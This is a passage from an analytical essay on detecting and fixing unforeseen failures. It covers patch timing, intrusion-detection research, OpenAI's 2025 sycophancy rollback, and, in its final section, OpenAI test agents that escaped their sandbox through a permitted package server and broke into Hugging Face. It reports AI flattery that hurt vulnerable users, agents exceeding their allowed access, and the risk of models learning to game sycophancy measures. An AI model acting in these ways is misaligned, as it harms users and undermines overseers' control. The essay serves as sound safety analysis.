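Garrity is less convincing when he says that only 0.8% of the findings had been fixed. That figure is the number of fixes divided by all 26,153 candidates, most of which no maintainer had seen. Maintainers had fixed 8.8% of the roughly 2,300 findings that the ledger listed as reported or fixed. Garrity also doubted Anthropic's true-positive rate because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. But a withdrawn entry isn't always a false finding, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that editing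 an entry's details gives it a new hash and retires the old one. He was right to suspect the counts, though. Three totals were lower in November than in October, mostly because Anthropic had discovered that many of its reports duplicated others it had sent.

### Attacks that begin before the patch

The harm from a slow repair depends on when attacks begin. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, tracks this as the *mean time-to-exploit*, the average number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw. The number is negative if the attack comes first. Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* gives Mandiant's averages as 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 44 for 2020 and early 2021, and 32 for 2021 and 2022. The average had fallen to −1 by 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends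 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at −7 for 2025.

This average can fall because attackers exploit already-patched flaws faster, or because zero-days make up a larger share of exploited flaws. Faster exploitation probably explains the fall from 44 days to 32, because the share of zero-days barely changed, from 61% to 62%. But matthewnichols (2024), in *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post on Google's security forum, counts 97 zero-days among 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, or 70%, so some of the later fall may come from the larger share of zero-days. The average also falls when investigators discover that an attack began earlier than they had thought. If they move the start of one attack back by 300 days, the mean for 100 flaws drops by three days.

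Some patches can arrive before attacks begin even when the mean is −7 days. Suppose attackers begin exploiting seven flaws 19 days before the patch and three flaws 21 days after it. The mean is (7 × −19 + 3 × 21) / 10, which is −7, but anyone who installs patches within three weeks avoids every attack on the last three flaws. The mean also excludes flaws that attackers aren't known to have exploited.

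Patching also helps with the other seven flaws, because more attacks usually follow the first. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before the July 2025 patch, and Help Net Security reports that three more did so afterwards. An organisation that the first two groups had ignored could still protect itself from the other three by patching, but the patch would not remove intruders who had already broken in. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90. A patch for a zero-day should therefore prompt a search for earlier break-ins, but logs kept for only 90 days don't go back far enough for that.

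News that a fix is coming can help attackers even without technical details, because it suggests which software has a flaw. The patch then narrows their search to the lines that changed. Silvanovich calls it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that exploitation starts the moment a patch appears. Charrier and colleagues saw that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its widespread use by several espionage groups linked to China was shrinking, which suggests that the groups are getting better at sharing exploits.

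### The costs of patching quickly

Testing and delivery, rather than writing the fix, usually limit how quickly a company can patch software in an emergency. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) divides patching into triage, development, testing, review by business partners, delivery to users and activation, which may require restarting a computer. Companies can rush most of these stages, but a badly tested update can destroy data or "brick" a phone, leaving it unable to work or even to receive a corrected update. Companies often release updates to a few users first to catch such problems early, which leaves everyone else exposed for longer. A bad update also makes people slower to install the next one.

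The organisations that install patches face their own backlog. Microsoft released fixes for a record 1,413 flaws at once in October 2026, according to *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026). Few companies can test that many changes against all their systems before installing them.

A faulty update can also do widespread damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights. The update was meant to help CrowdStrike's software recognise new attack techniques, and the company had not released it in stages. Staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

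Some companies prepare a way to switch off the vulnerable part of a program instead. A *feature flag* is a setting that a program reads from the company's server to decide which code to run. In 2019 Apple used one to disable group calls in FaceTime after a flaw let callers eavesdrop. Changing a flag requires sending very little data, and the company can test both settings in advance. Users lose the feature for a while, but developers get time to write and test a patch.

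### Rolling back a model and retraining it

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can switch every user back to the previous version at once, without asking anyone to install anything, and it already knows how that version behaves in ordinary use. Rollback works only if the earlier version lacks the failure. Going from GPT-5.5 back to GPT-5.1 would not have fixed OpenAI's goblin problem, because both models had it. Rollback also doesn't undo what an agent has already done, such as filling a wiki with posts.

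Developers of open-weight models don't have this option. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can keep a copy. The developer can release a corrected model, but it can't make people switch, and someone who wants the old behaviour has a reason not to. Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days can give the developer of a hosted model time to protect every user, but when the weights are public, the delay mostly gives businesses that run the model time to add filters around it. Other copies will still have the flaw when it is disclosed.

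Retraining can remove an unwanted tendency from future versions of a model, but unlike a typical software patch, it adjusts a vast number of weights together. It may therefore alter behaviour unrelated to the failure, so the developer has to test the whole model again.

Those tests can put an upper limit on how often the failure still happens, but they can't show that it never will. Suppose a developer retrains a model and runs it 1,000 times on suitable tasks without seeing the failure. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%. On a service that handles a million similar tasks a day, a rate just under that would still mean almost 3,000 failures daily.

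## How intrusion detection compared anomalies with specifications

Developers can only patch flaws that somebody has found. Since the 1980s, security researchers have also tried to catch attacks on unknown flaws by monitoring what computers do. They tried both anomaly-based and specification-based detection. Their results matter for AI because developers looking for first-occurrence failures have the same two options.

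### Learning what is normal

Dorothy Denning of the research institute SRI International set out the anomaly-based approach in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She reasoned that anyone exploiting a flaw has to use the computer abnormally, so a detector can look for abnormal use without knowing what the flaw is. For example, someone guessing passwords causes many failed logins, and someone who has taken over an account may run different programs than its owner does.

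In her model, the computer records who did what to which file or program, and the detector condenses these records into profiles. One profile might contain the average length of a user's sessions and their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. If the average is 40 minutes and the standard deviation is five, a detector that allows four standard deviations either way would flag any session shorter than 20 minutes or longer than an hour. A theorem called Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of normal sessions outside that range to 1/4², or 6.25%, whatever their distribution. The true share is usually far smaller, but the theorem still allows dozens of false alarms per thousand normal sessions.

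People also change their habits, so later systems updated their profiles gradually. A patient intruder could exploit this by changing an account's behavior slowly enough for its profile to adapt.

Programs behave more regularly than people. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) monitored Unix programs that run with full control of the computer. A program can do little damage without making *system calls*, which are requests for the operating system to act for it, for instance by opening a file or starting another program. The researchers recorded only the order of these calls, not other details such as which files the program opened. They modelled the idea on the immune system, which can attack a microbe it has never met because the microbe is foreign to the body.

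Their method starts with a trace, a list of the calls that a program makes during a normal run. They illustrate it with this one:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

(*Mmap* makes a file available in memory, and *getrlimit* asks how much of a resource the program may use.) The detector notes which calls follow which, in this case up to three places later:

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
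|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

It then checks new traces against the table. Suppose the program's fourth call is *open* instead of *mmap*:

open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

This trace has seven pairs of calls one place apart, six pairs two places apart and five pairs three places apart, or 18 in all. Four of them are not in the table:

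- *open* with another *open* one place later
- *read* with *open* two places later
- *open* with *getrlimit* two places later
- *open* with another *open* three places later

The trace therefore scores 4/18, or 22%.

A harmless change can also raise the score. If the program reads its first file twice, the trace has nine calls and 21 pairs, three of which are unfamiliar, for a score of 14%. An attack can score zero if someone tricks the program into opening the password file instead of its usual file but the calls come in the usual order, because every pair is then in the table.

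Forrest and colleagues ran a realistic test on sendmail, a large program that delivers email. They sent 112 varied messages, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. Looking up to five calls ahead, they needed only about 1,500 table entries to describe all this activity, and hardly any new entries appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other common programs were easy to tell apart from sendmail because about 5% to 32% of their call pairs were not in its table.

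The researchers then ran three attacks on sendmail and one on the printing program lpr, which they compared with its own table. They also created a forwarding loop, a harmless mistake in which two accounts keep forwarding the same email to each other.

| Event | Unfamiliar pairs |
|---|---|
| Adding an email's text to a protected file | 4.1% |
| Running the attacker's code through an overlong error message (four runs) | 1.5% to 4.2% |
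| Overwriting a file through lpr | 1.4% |
| Overwriting a file through an old mail alias | 0.3% |
| Forwarding loop | 1.8% |

All the attacks left traces, but the loop scored higher than some of them. A single threshold high enough to exclude the loop would also have excluded the alias attack, the lpr attack and one run of the error-message attack. The researchers set no threshold and did not estimate a false-alarm rate. They had kept adding new patterns from normal messages to the table until none were left, so those messages could not have caused a false alarm.

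They expected to miss an intruder who logs in with someone else's password. They also expected to miss *race conditions*, in which an attacker grabs a file after a privileged program creates it but before the program restricts access to it. These attacks don't change the calls the program makes. An attacker who knows the table can also disguise an attack by adding harmless calls until every short sequence looks familiar. This is called a mimicry attack, and Stony Brook Secure Systems Lab's *Research on Intrusion and Anomaly Detection*, a list of the lab's publications, includes a practical version from 2008.

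### Writing down what is allowed

Researchers at the University of California, Davis started from what privileged programs are supposed to do. UC Davis' *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* points out that the flaws in these programs are often subtle and hard to find, but a program's purpose can be much easier to state. In *Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in Distributed Systems* (1997), Calvin Ko, Manfred Ruschitzka and Karl Levitt wrote specifications for 15 privileged Unix programs. Their detector compared the computers' activity records with these specifications as the programs ran.

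Specifications can catch some race conditions. Rdist, a program for copying files between computers, used to write each new file under a temporary name and then set its permissions. Between these two steps, a user could replace the temporary file with a link to another program, and rdist would give that program special privileges. The order of the system calls was normal, so a detector like Forrest's would probably have missed the attack. A rule that rdist may change permissions only on files it has created would catch the attack, even if whoever wrote the rule had never heard of the flaw.

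A monitor can also use such a rule to stop an attack, because it can check each system call before the operating system carries it out and refuse any that breaks the rule. *Synthesizing Fast Intrusion Prevention/Detection Systems from High-Level Specifications* (Sekar and Uppuluri, 1999) presents a system designed to do this, which uses written patterns of system calls to describe intended behaviour. A monitor could refuse unusual calls too, but it would then block legitimate work whenever a user did something new.

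Some rules can't be enforced this way. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* showed that a monitor that sees only the steps a program has taken so far can enforce a rule only if the program must break it at a definite moment. "Never send a message after reading the password file" qualifies, but "answer every request eventually" doesn't, because a program that hasn't answered yet might still do so. A general ban on leaking a secret doesn't qualify either. To tell whether a message reveals the secret, the monitor would need to know what the program would have sent if the secret had been different.

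The main practical obstacle to specification-based detection was that somebody had to write a specification for every monitored program and revise it when the program changed, which few organisations wanted to do. In the patent application *Automatically generating valid behavior specifications for intrusion detection*, Ko (2002) proposed generating specifications from examples of valid system calls. This saves labour but brings back a weakness of learned baselines. If the examples leave out a legitimate but rare action, the specification may forbid it.

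### Tests on a simulated network

In 1998 and 1999, DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for large public tests of intrusion detectors. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a network that imitated a small government site, filled it with artificial traffic and attacked it. The best detectors in the 1998 test missed roughly half of the new attacks in two categories, including some that gave outsiders full control of a computer.

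Lippmann, Haines and colleagues (2000) describe the 1999 test, which had three weeks of training data, two weeks of test data and more than 200 attacks of 58 types. The systems from the eight participating research sites raised fewer than ten false alarms a day, but they again did poorly on attacks that were new to them.

Uppuluri and Sekar (2001) tested written specifications on the 1999 data and in a live DARPA evaluation that year, as described in *Experiences with specification-based intrusion detection*. They report detecting both known and unknown attacks with a "very low rate of false positives", after only "modest efforts" to build the system. This is encouraging, but they were testing their own system, and an ordinary network administrator may need considerably more effort than the people who designed the specification language.

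In *Specification-based Anomaly Detection*, Sekar, Gupta and colleagues (2002) combined the two approaches. They wrote a specification for a gateway, the computer that passes traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. When a packet of data arrives for a computer inside the network, the gateway normally passes it on. If it hasn't done so within 60 seconds, the detector records a timeout. A few timeouts are normal, so the specification allows them, and the detector learns how often they usually happen. It does the same for every other step in the specification, over periods ranging from a thousandth of a second to about 17 minutes.

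Attackers often begin by sending packets to many addresses to find out which ones are in use. Many of the addresses don't exist, so the gateway can't deliver the packets and the number of timeouts jumps. The detector can catch this sweep without a description of the attack, because it counts the events that the specification identifies, including timeouts, and checks whether the counts are too high against a learned baseline.

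The hybrid detected all 43 attacks within its scope, about a fifth of those in the evaluation, with an average of 5.5 false alarms a day. Sekar and colleagues had written specifications for only two basic internet protocols, so they tested only attacks that scan a network or overload it. They also left out attacks that needed only one malicious packet, because the detector relied on repetition, and a few others because of gaps or damage in the recorded traffic.

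Two specifications were enough because nearly all internet traffic uses the same few protocols, which public standards and textbooks already describe. An organisation, by contrast, may run hundreds of programs that have no such description. The researchers made their rules looser than the official standards because products differ slightly in how they follow the standards, and strict rules would have flagged harmless differences.

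In a second test, the researchers used the hybrid to detect email viruses on a simulated network with 400 users. It detected the virus in all seven runs where other defences failed to stop it, taking between 2.2 and 36.4 minutes. It raised no false alarms, but the researchers had tuned it to wait until a virus was out of control, which makes false alarms easier to avoid. They did this because the only available response was to shut down many of the computers.

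The DARPA results are also less reliable than they look, because the background traffic was artificial. In 2000 the computer scientist John McHugh objected that Lincoln Laboratory had published no evidence that its traffic would cause false alarms at a realistic rate. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Detecting Attacks by Identifying Anomalies in Network Traffic*, Mahoney reported that his best system caught 75% of novel attacks by outsiders with ten false alarms a day, but he called this result misleading because the attacks differed from the background in ways unrelated to being attacks. For example, every packet carries a counter that limits how many times routers can forward it, and certain starting values produced counter readings that appeared only in hostile traffic. After comparing the simulation with traffic from a real university server, Mahoney estimated that his system would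 catch 30% of the attacks there, or 47% if its operators accepted 50 false alarms a day.

Tests on simulated traffic probably overstate the performance of learned baselines more than that of written rules. A learning system can pick up any accidental difference between attacks and background traffic, whereas a rule about file permissions uses only the feature its author chose. But these tests can overstate the performance of rules too, if the simulated traffic leaves out the unusual but legitimate things that real users do.

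### Why most alarms can be false

When attacks are rare, most of the alarms raised by even an accurate detector can be false. Stefan Axelsson explained why in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that produces 1,000,000 activity records a day and suffers two intrusions, which leave ten records each, so only 20 of the day's records are hostile.

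Let *p* be the share of records that are hostile, *d* the share of hostile records that the detector flags, and *f* its false-alarm rate. Bayes' formula gives the chance that a flagged record is really hostile:

P(hostile | alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose the detector catches every intrusion, so *d* is 1, and flags only one in 100,000 harmless records. It raises 20 true alarms and about ten false ones, so about two alarms in three are right. If it flags one in 1,000 harmless records instead, the number of false alarms rises to about 1,000, and only one alarm in 51 is right.

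| False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

Missing some attacks lowers this percentage much less than raising false alarms does. If the detector in the top row caught only 70% of the hostile records, it would raise 14 true alarms and ten false ones, so 58% of its alarms would still be true. At ten minutes per alarm, the 1,020 daily alarms in the bottom row would take 170 hours to check. Staff who can't keep up will start to ignore alarms, including the true ones.

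The result depends on what counts as an alarm. Staff need only one alarm to discover an intrusion that leaves ten records, and a single faulty computer might cause hundreds of false alarms that they can dismiss together. Sekar and colleagues merged alarms that came within a few minutes of each other, so their figure of 5.5 a day can't be compared directly with Axelsson's rates per record.

The same reasoning applies to merged alarms. The hybrid's test included 43 attacks, or three or four a day. If each attack caused one alarm, about two in five alarms were real. On a network with one such attack a week and the same number of false alarms a day, about one in 40 alarms would be real.

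Bayes' formula applies equally to written rules. Specifications did better in the early tests, apparently because their false-alarm rates were lower, but a badly written rule that flags one harmless record in 1,000 would produce just as many false alarms. If the monitor blocks whatever it flags, each false alarm also stops legitimate work.

### Why organisations rarely used learned detectors

Sekar and colleagues wrote in 2002 that few organisations had deployed anomaly detection, and they blamed false alarms. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson described much the same situation in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why machine learning had succeeded in spam filters and product recommendations, while the intrusion detectors that organisations used mostly relied on signatures.

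Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at recognising familiar things than at finding new ones. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, then sorts each new message into the group it most resembles. A detector for unknown attacks has examples only of normal traffic, so it has to treat everything else as suspicious. This works only if the examples cover nearly everything normal. Network traffic is too varied for that, since even harmless traffic can surge or change in other ways without warning.

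Mistakes also matter more in security. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. The analyst also has to work out what an alarm means, because unusual traffic is not necessarily harmful. Heavy file-sharing might break the rules at a company but be ordinary at a university. A broken rule at least shows the analyst what a program did wrong, whereas an anomaly score may not.

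Sommer and Paxson advised researchers working on learned detection to look for a narrow class of attacks, find out what a detector has learned and test it on real traffic. They did not conclude that the approach was hopeless. Sekar's group, the Stony Brook Secure Systems Lab, had similar preferences. Its *Learning and Anomaly Detection Techniques* describes avoiding "heavy-weight machine learning techniques" in favour of simple models that behave predictably.

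Later research suggests that many of these problems persisted. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), by Daniel Arp, Erwin Quiring and colleagues, examined 30 papers published at leading security conferences over the previous decade. It checked them for ten common mistakes, such as using unrepresentative data, testing only in a laboratory and neglecting how rare attacks are. Every paper had at least three. The researchers also retested Kitsune, a detector built from many small neural networks, on traffic from Mirai, malicious software that takes over household devices, and found that a simple statistical threshold performed about as well. The survey covered machine learning across security, so it doesn't measure how many organisations use anomaly detection. Commercial security products now often include learned baselines, but usually alongside signatures and rules.

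### What each approach assumes about the unknown

Anomaly-based detection assumes that harm differs from the baseline in something the detector measures, and by more than harmless events usually do. Forrest and colleagues measured the order of system calls, so they could not detect an attack that changed only the name of a file. The baseline must also be reasonably free of the harm in question. For example, a detector trained on data from computers during the 30-month attack on the Windows shortcut flaw could have treated the attack as normal.

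Specification-based detection assumes that harm will break a rule someone thought to write, and that the monitor can see the violation. Whoever writes the rule has to think of the limit, but doesn't have to foresee the attack. The rule for rdist would work against many tricks that nobody had yet invented, because all of them end with rdist changing a file it didn't create.

The two assumptions can hold or fail independently, as some of the attacks above show:

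| | Breaks a likely rule | Breaks no likely rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks unusual** | An attacker's code makes sendmail open a command line | Someone sends valid packets to hundreds of unused addresses |
| **Looks normal** | A user tricks rdist into changing another program's permissions | An intruder with a stolen password reads the files its owner reads every day |

The outcomes in these examples depend on what the detector measures and which rules exist. A baseline that included file names might reveal the rdist attack, and a limit on failed deliveries would catch the address sweep. The same is true when researchers compare the behaviour of AI agents, look for anomalies inside models or enforce written rules on agents.

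Using both methods covers more of the table but combines their false alarms. Staff could reduce these by investigating only events that both methods flag, but they would then miss the rdist attack and the address sweep. Neither policy catches the intruder with the stolen password, who does nothing unusual and breaks no rule that the computer can check. The owner might still discover the theft by noticing a login from a day when they were on holiday.

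## The ChatGPT flattery update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI had rough versions of both kinds of detection. Experienced testers tried each new model and could notice odd behaviour, and a written rule forbade flattery. Neither stopped the company from releasing an update that made ChatGPT give people a lot of unearned praise. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or excessive agreement.

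### What changed and what users saw

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in the last stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also changed the model's memory of users and used fresher training data.

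Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. These explanations are plausible, but neither post reports retraining the model without the ratings, which would show how much they mattered.

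OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a more disturbing case, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

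### What each check showed

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The results for this update generally looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly looked for harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. Someone who shares a bad business plan isn't malicious, so a test for malicious use wouldn't flag the model for praising the plan. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the update, called HH inside the company, was among the candidates that scored highest for intelligence and safety.

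OpenAI then ran an A/B test to compare how a small number of users responded to several candidates. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The trial measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, whether users liked the answers, so it gave less independent support for the update than it appeared to. If flattery had raised the model's scores in training, it would probably do so again in the trial.

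The only warning came from people, including some of the expert testers who talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". They thought that this one felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never made it into the formal test results.

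OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had worked as an informal anomaly detector, since they knew how earlier versions behaved and could notice a change that no test measured. But a feeling that something is off is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs or how bad it is, and testers may feel uneasy about good updates too.

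Suppose that one update in ten has a serious flaw, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 30% of the sound ones. By Bayes' formula, an update that makes them uneasy has a 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27), or about 23%, chance of being flawed. That may be too low to justify cancelling a release, but it is easily high enough to justify taking a few days to find out what bothered them. OpenAI could, for example, have checked a few hundred of HH's answers for unearned praise. Neither post-mortem mentions a follow-up like this.

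### A rule without a test

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. The version that OpenAI (2025) published on 11 April, two weeks before the update, has a section titled "Don't be sycophantic". It requires models to keep the facts in an answer the same however the user phrases the question, and to give constructive feedback when asked for criticism. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables, and an answer that praises the poem without mentioning this breaks the rule.

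In February, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) also announced that staff were collecting difficult prompts to test how well models followed each principle in the document. Specification-based detection needs both a rule and a way to see when a model breaks it. When HH was ready for release, OpenAI had a rule on flattery, but a model could still break it without failing any release test.

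Parts of this rule are hard to check from a single conversation. Telling whether a model changed its answer to please someone requires knowing how it would have answered a person with the opposite opinion. Fred Schneider's rule against leaking secrets has the same problem. Testers can check for such changes by asking the model the same question twice, with opposite opinions attached, and comparing the answers. Whether praise is deserved is a matter of judgment, so a person or another model has to grade it.

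### Three days to notice, two to reverse

OpenAI watched how people used the update over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The undetected period, counted from the start of the rollout, was three days. Late on Sunday night the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the repair period was about two days.

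Both periods were short for reasons that don't apply to many other failures. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and anyone who asked it about a silly idea could see the problem and post the answer online. Most of the zero-day attacks in Symantec's data reached very few computers. OpenAI also hosted the model itself, so it could roll the update back for everyone.

These figures assume that the problem started with HH and ended when OpenAI withdrew it, but GG, the late-March update that OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. If GG counts as part of the same failure, the problem went undetected for about a month. The repair period then lasted at least 102 days, from the Sunday when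 OpenAI recognised the problem to 7 August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default.

Even the one-month figure depends on what counts as recognition. In March, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times that these messages alerted the company to the new behaviour.

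Harm in private conversations was much harder to see than silly praise. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases don't prove that the chatbot caused each crisis, and not all of them involved HH. But public ridicule exposed HH in a weekend, while some people had spent weeks or months in such conversations without drawing similar attention.

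### Whether the failure was new

AI researchers knew about sycophancy long before April 2025. One named the risk in 2021, and Anthropic had a test for it in 2022. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) credits Perez and colleagues with first revealing the behaviour at scale, and Sharma and colleagues with tracing it to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. OpenAI explained its own failure in a very similar way. By this argument, HH was not a first-occurrence failure, and only its severity and setting were new.

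The argument is largely right. OpenAI knew of the risk, had written a rule against it and could have built a test for it. It was more like a company that hadn't installed an available patch than one hit by a zero-day attack.

It is less clear that the older tests would have caught everything HH did. Perez and colleagues used prompts about opinions, and a model could pass such a test and still praise a foolish business plan or encourage someone to go hungry. A later benchmark, ELEPHANT, covers more of this behavior by measuring "social sycophancy", or excessive protection of a user's self-image. The post-mortems don't include HH's score on any sycophancy test, so the question remains open.

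### Turning the failure into a signature

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to let volunteers test updates early and to announce even small updates publicly.

For GPT-5, OpenAI went further and used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores mean less sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, the standard model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

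Training a model to score well on a measure can teach it to game the measure. *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the reduction in flattery but warns that, in the long run, this kind of training could produce flattery that people don't notice, which would be more dangerous.

Outside tests can help check for this. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations in which another AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Human graders found about three times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, in GPT-4o as in GPT-5 in the ordinary ChatGPT interface. This supports OpenAI's claim of improvement, although GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

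The same study found that GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API, the connection that developers use, as it did in the chat interface. A retest of one API model two months later found that its behaviour had reversed. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in another interface, or even through the same API a few months later.

Small changes in a test can also affect the result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites evidence that models score quite differently when users phrase the same input as a question instead of an assertion. It also cites an experiment in which asking "are you sure?" led ten models to change 46% of their answers on average. The Decoder describes a study that compared eleven models with people, using 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions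 in 51% of cases.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Developers have reduced sycophancy without eliminating it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people sought personal advice. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't. Anthropic used these patterns to create training scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic about relationships as Opus 4.6. The company cautions that other changes between the two models may have contributed.

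Correcting one fault can cause the opposite fault. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer that tests only for flattery would miss the increase.

In a broader comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models, including leading ones from September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for what the user was inclined to do than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. This is consistent with the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, because a model can stop overpraising users and still favour arguments they want to hear.

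The same researchers ran an experiment with 1,500 people that gives some reason to doubt that users simply love flattery. Participants who talked to a chatbot instructed to be especially sycophantic found it slightly less useful than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. HH's trial users may have liked other things about the update, since the A/B test compared whole versions of the model. But the experiment covered short conversations about set decisions, and people may value flattery more in a chatbot they talk to every day.

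OpenAI faced conflicting signals again in August 2026, when it replaced ChatGPT's default models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) has no section on sycophancy, but it reports tests for emotional reliance, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced in October 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable responses fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was statistically significant. A live trial showed no increase in bad responses, and OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

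This time the warning came from the offline test, and the live trial measured harmful responses as well as popularity. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult, so the decision was easier to defend than the one in 2025. But conversations about self-harm are a small share of ChatGPT's use, so a live trial would need a very large number of users to rule out a modest increase in bad responses.

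## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI had clearer warnings this time than with ChatGPT's flattery, which had only made testers vaguely uneasy. Staff had noticed an agent breaking the rules in late May, investigated an alert on 27 June and dealt with an outage on 5 July. Each time, the testing continued or soon resumed.

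The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and some were probably impossible, but the agents rarely gave up.

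### How a permitted server became a way out

The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them connect to its own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. Artifactory could reach the internet to download the packages the agents requested.

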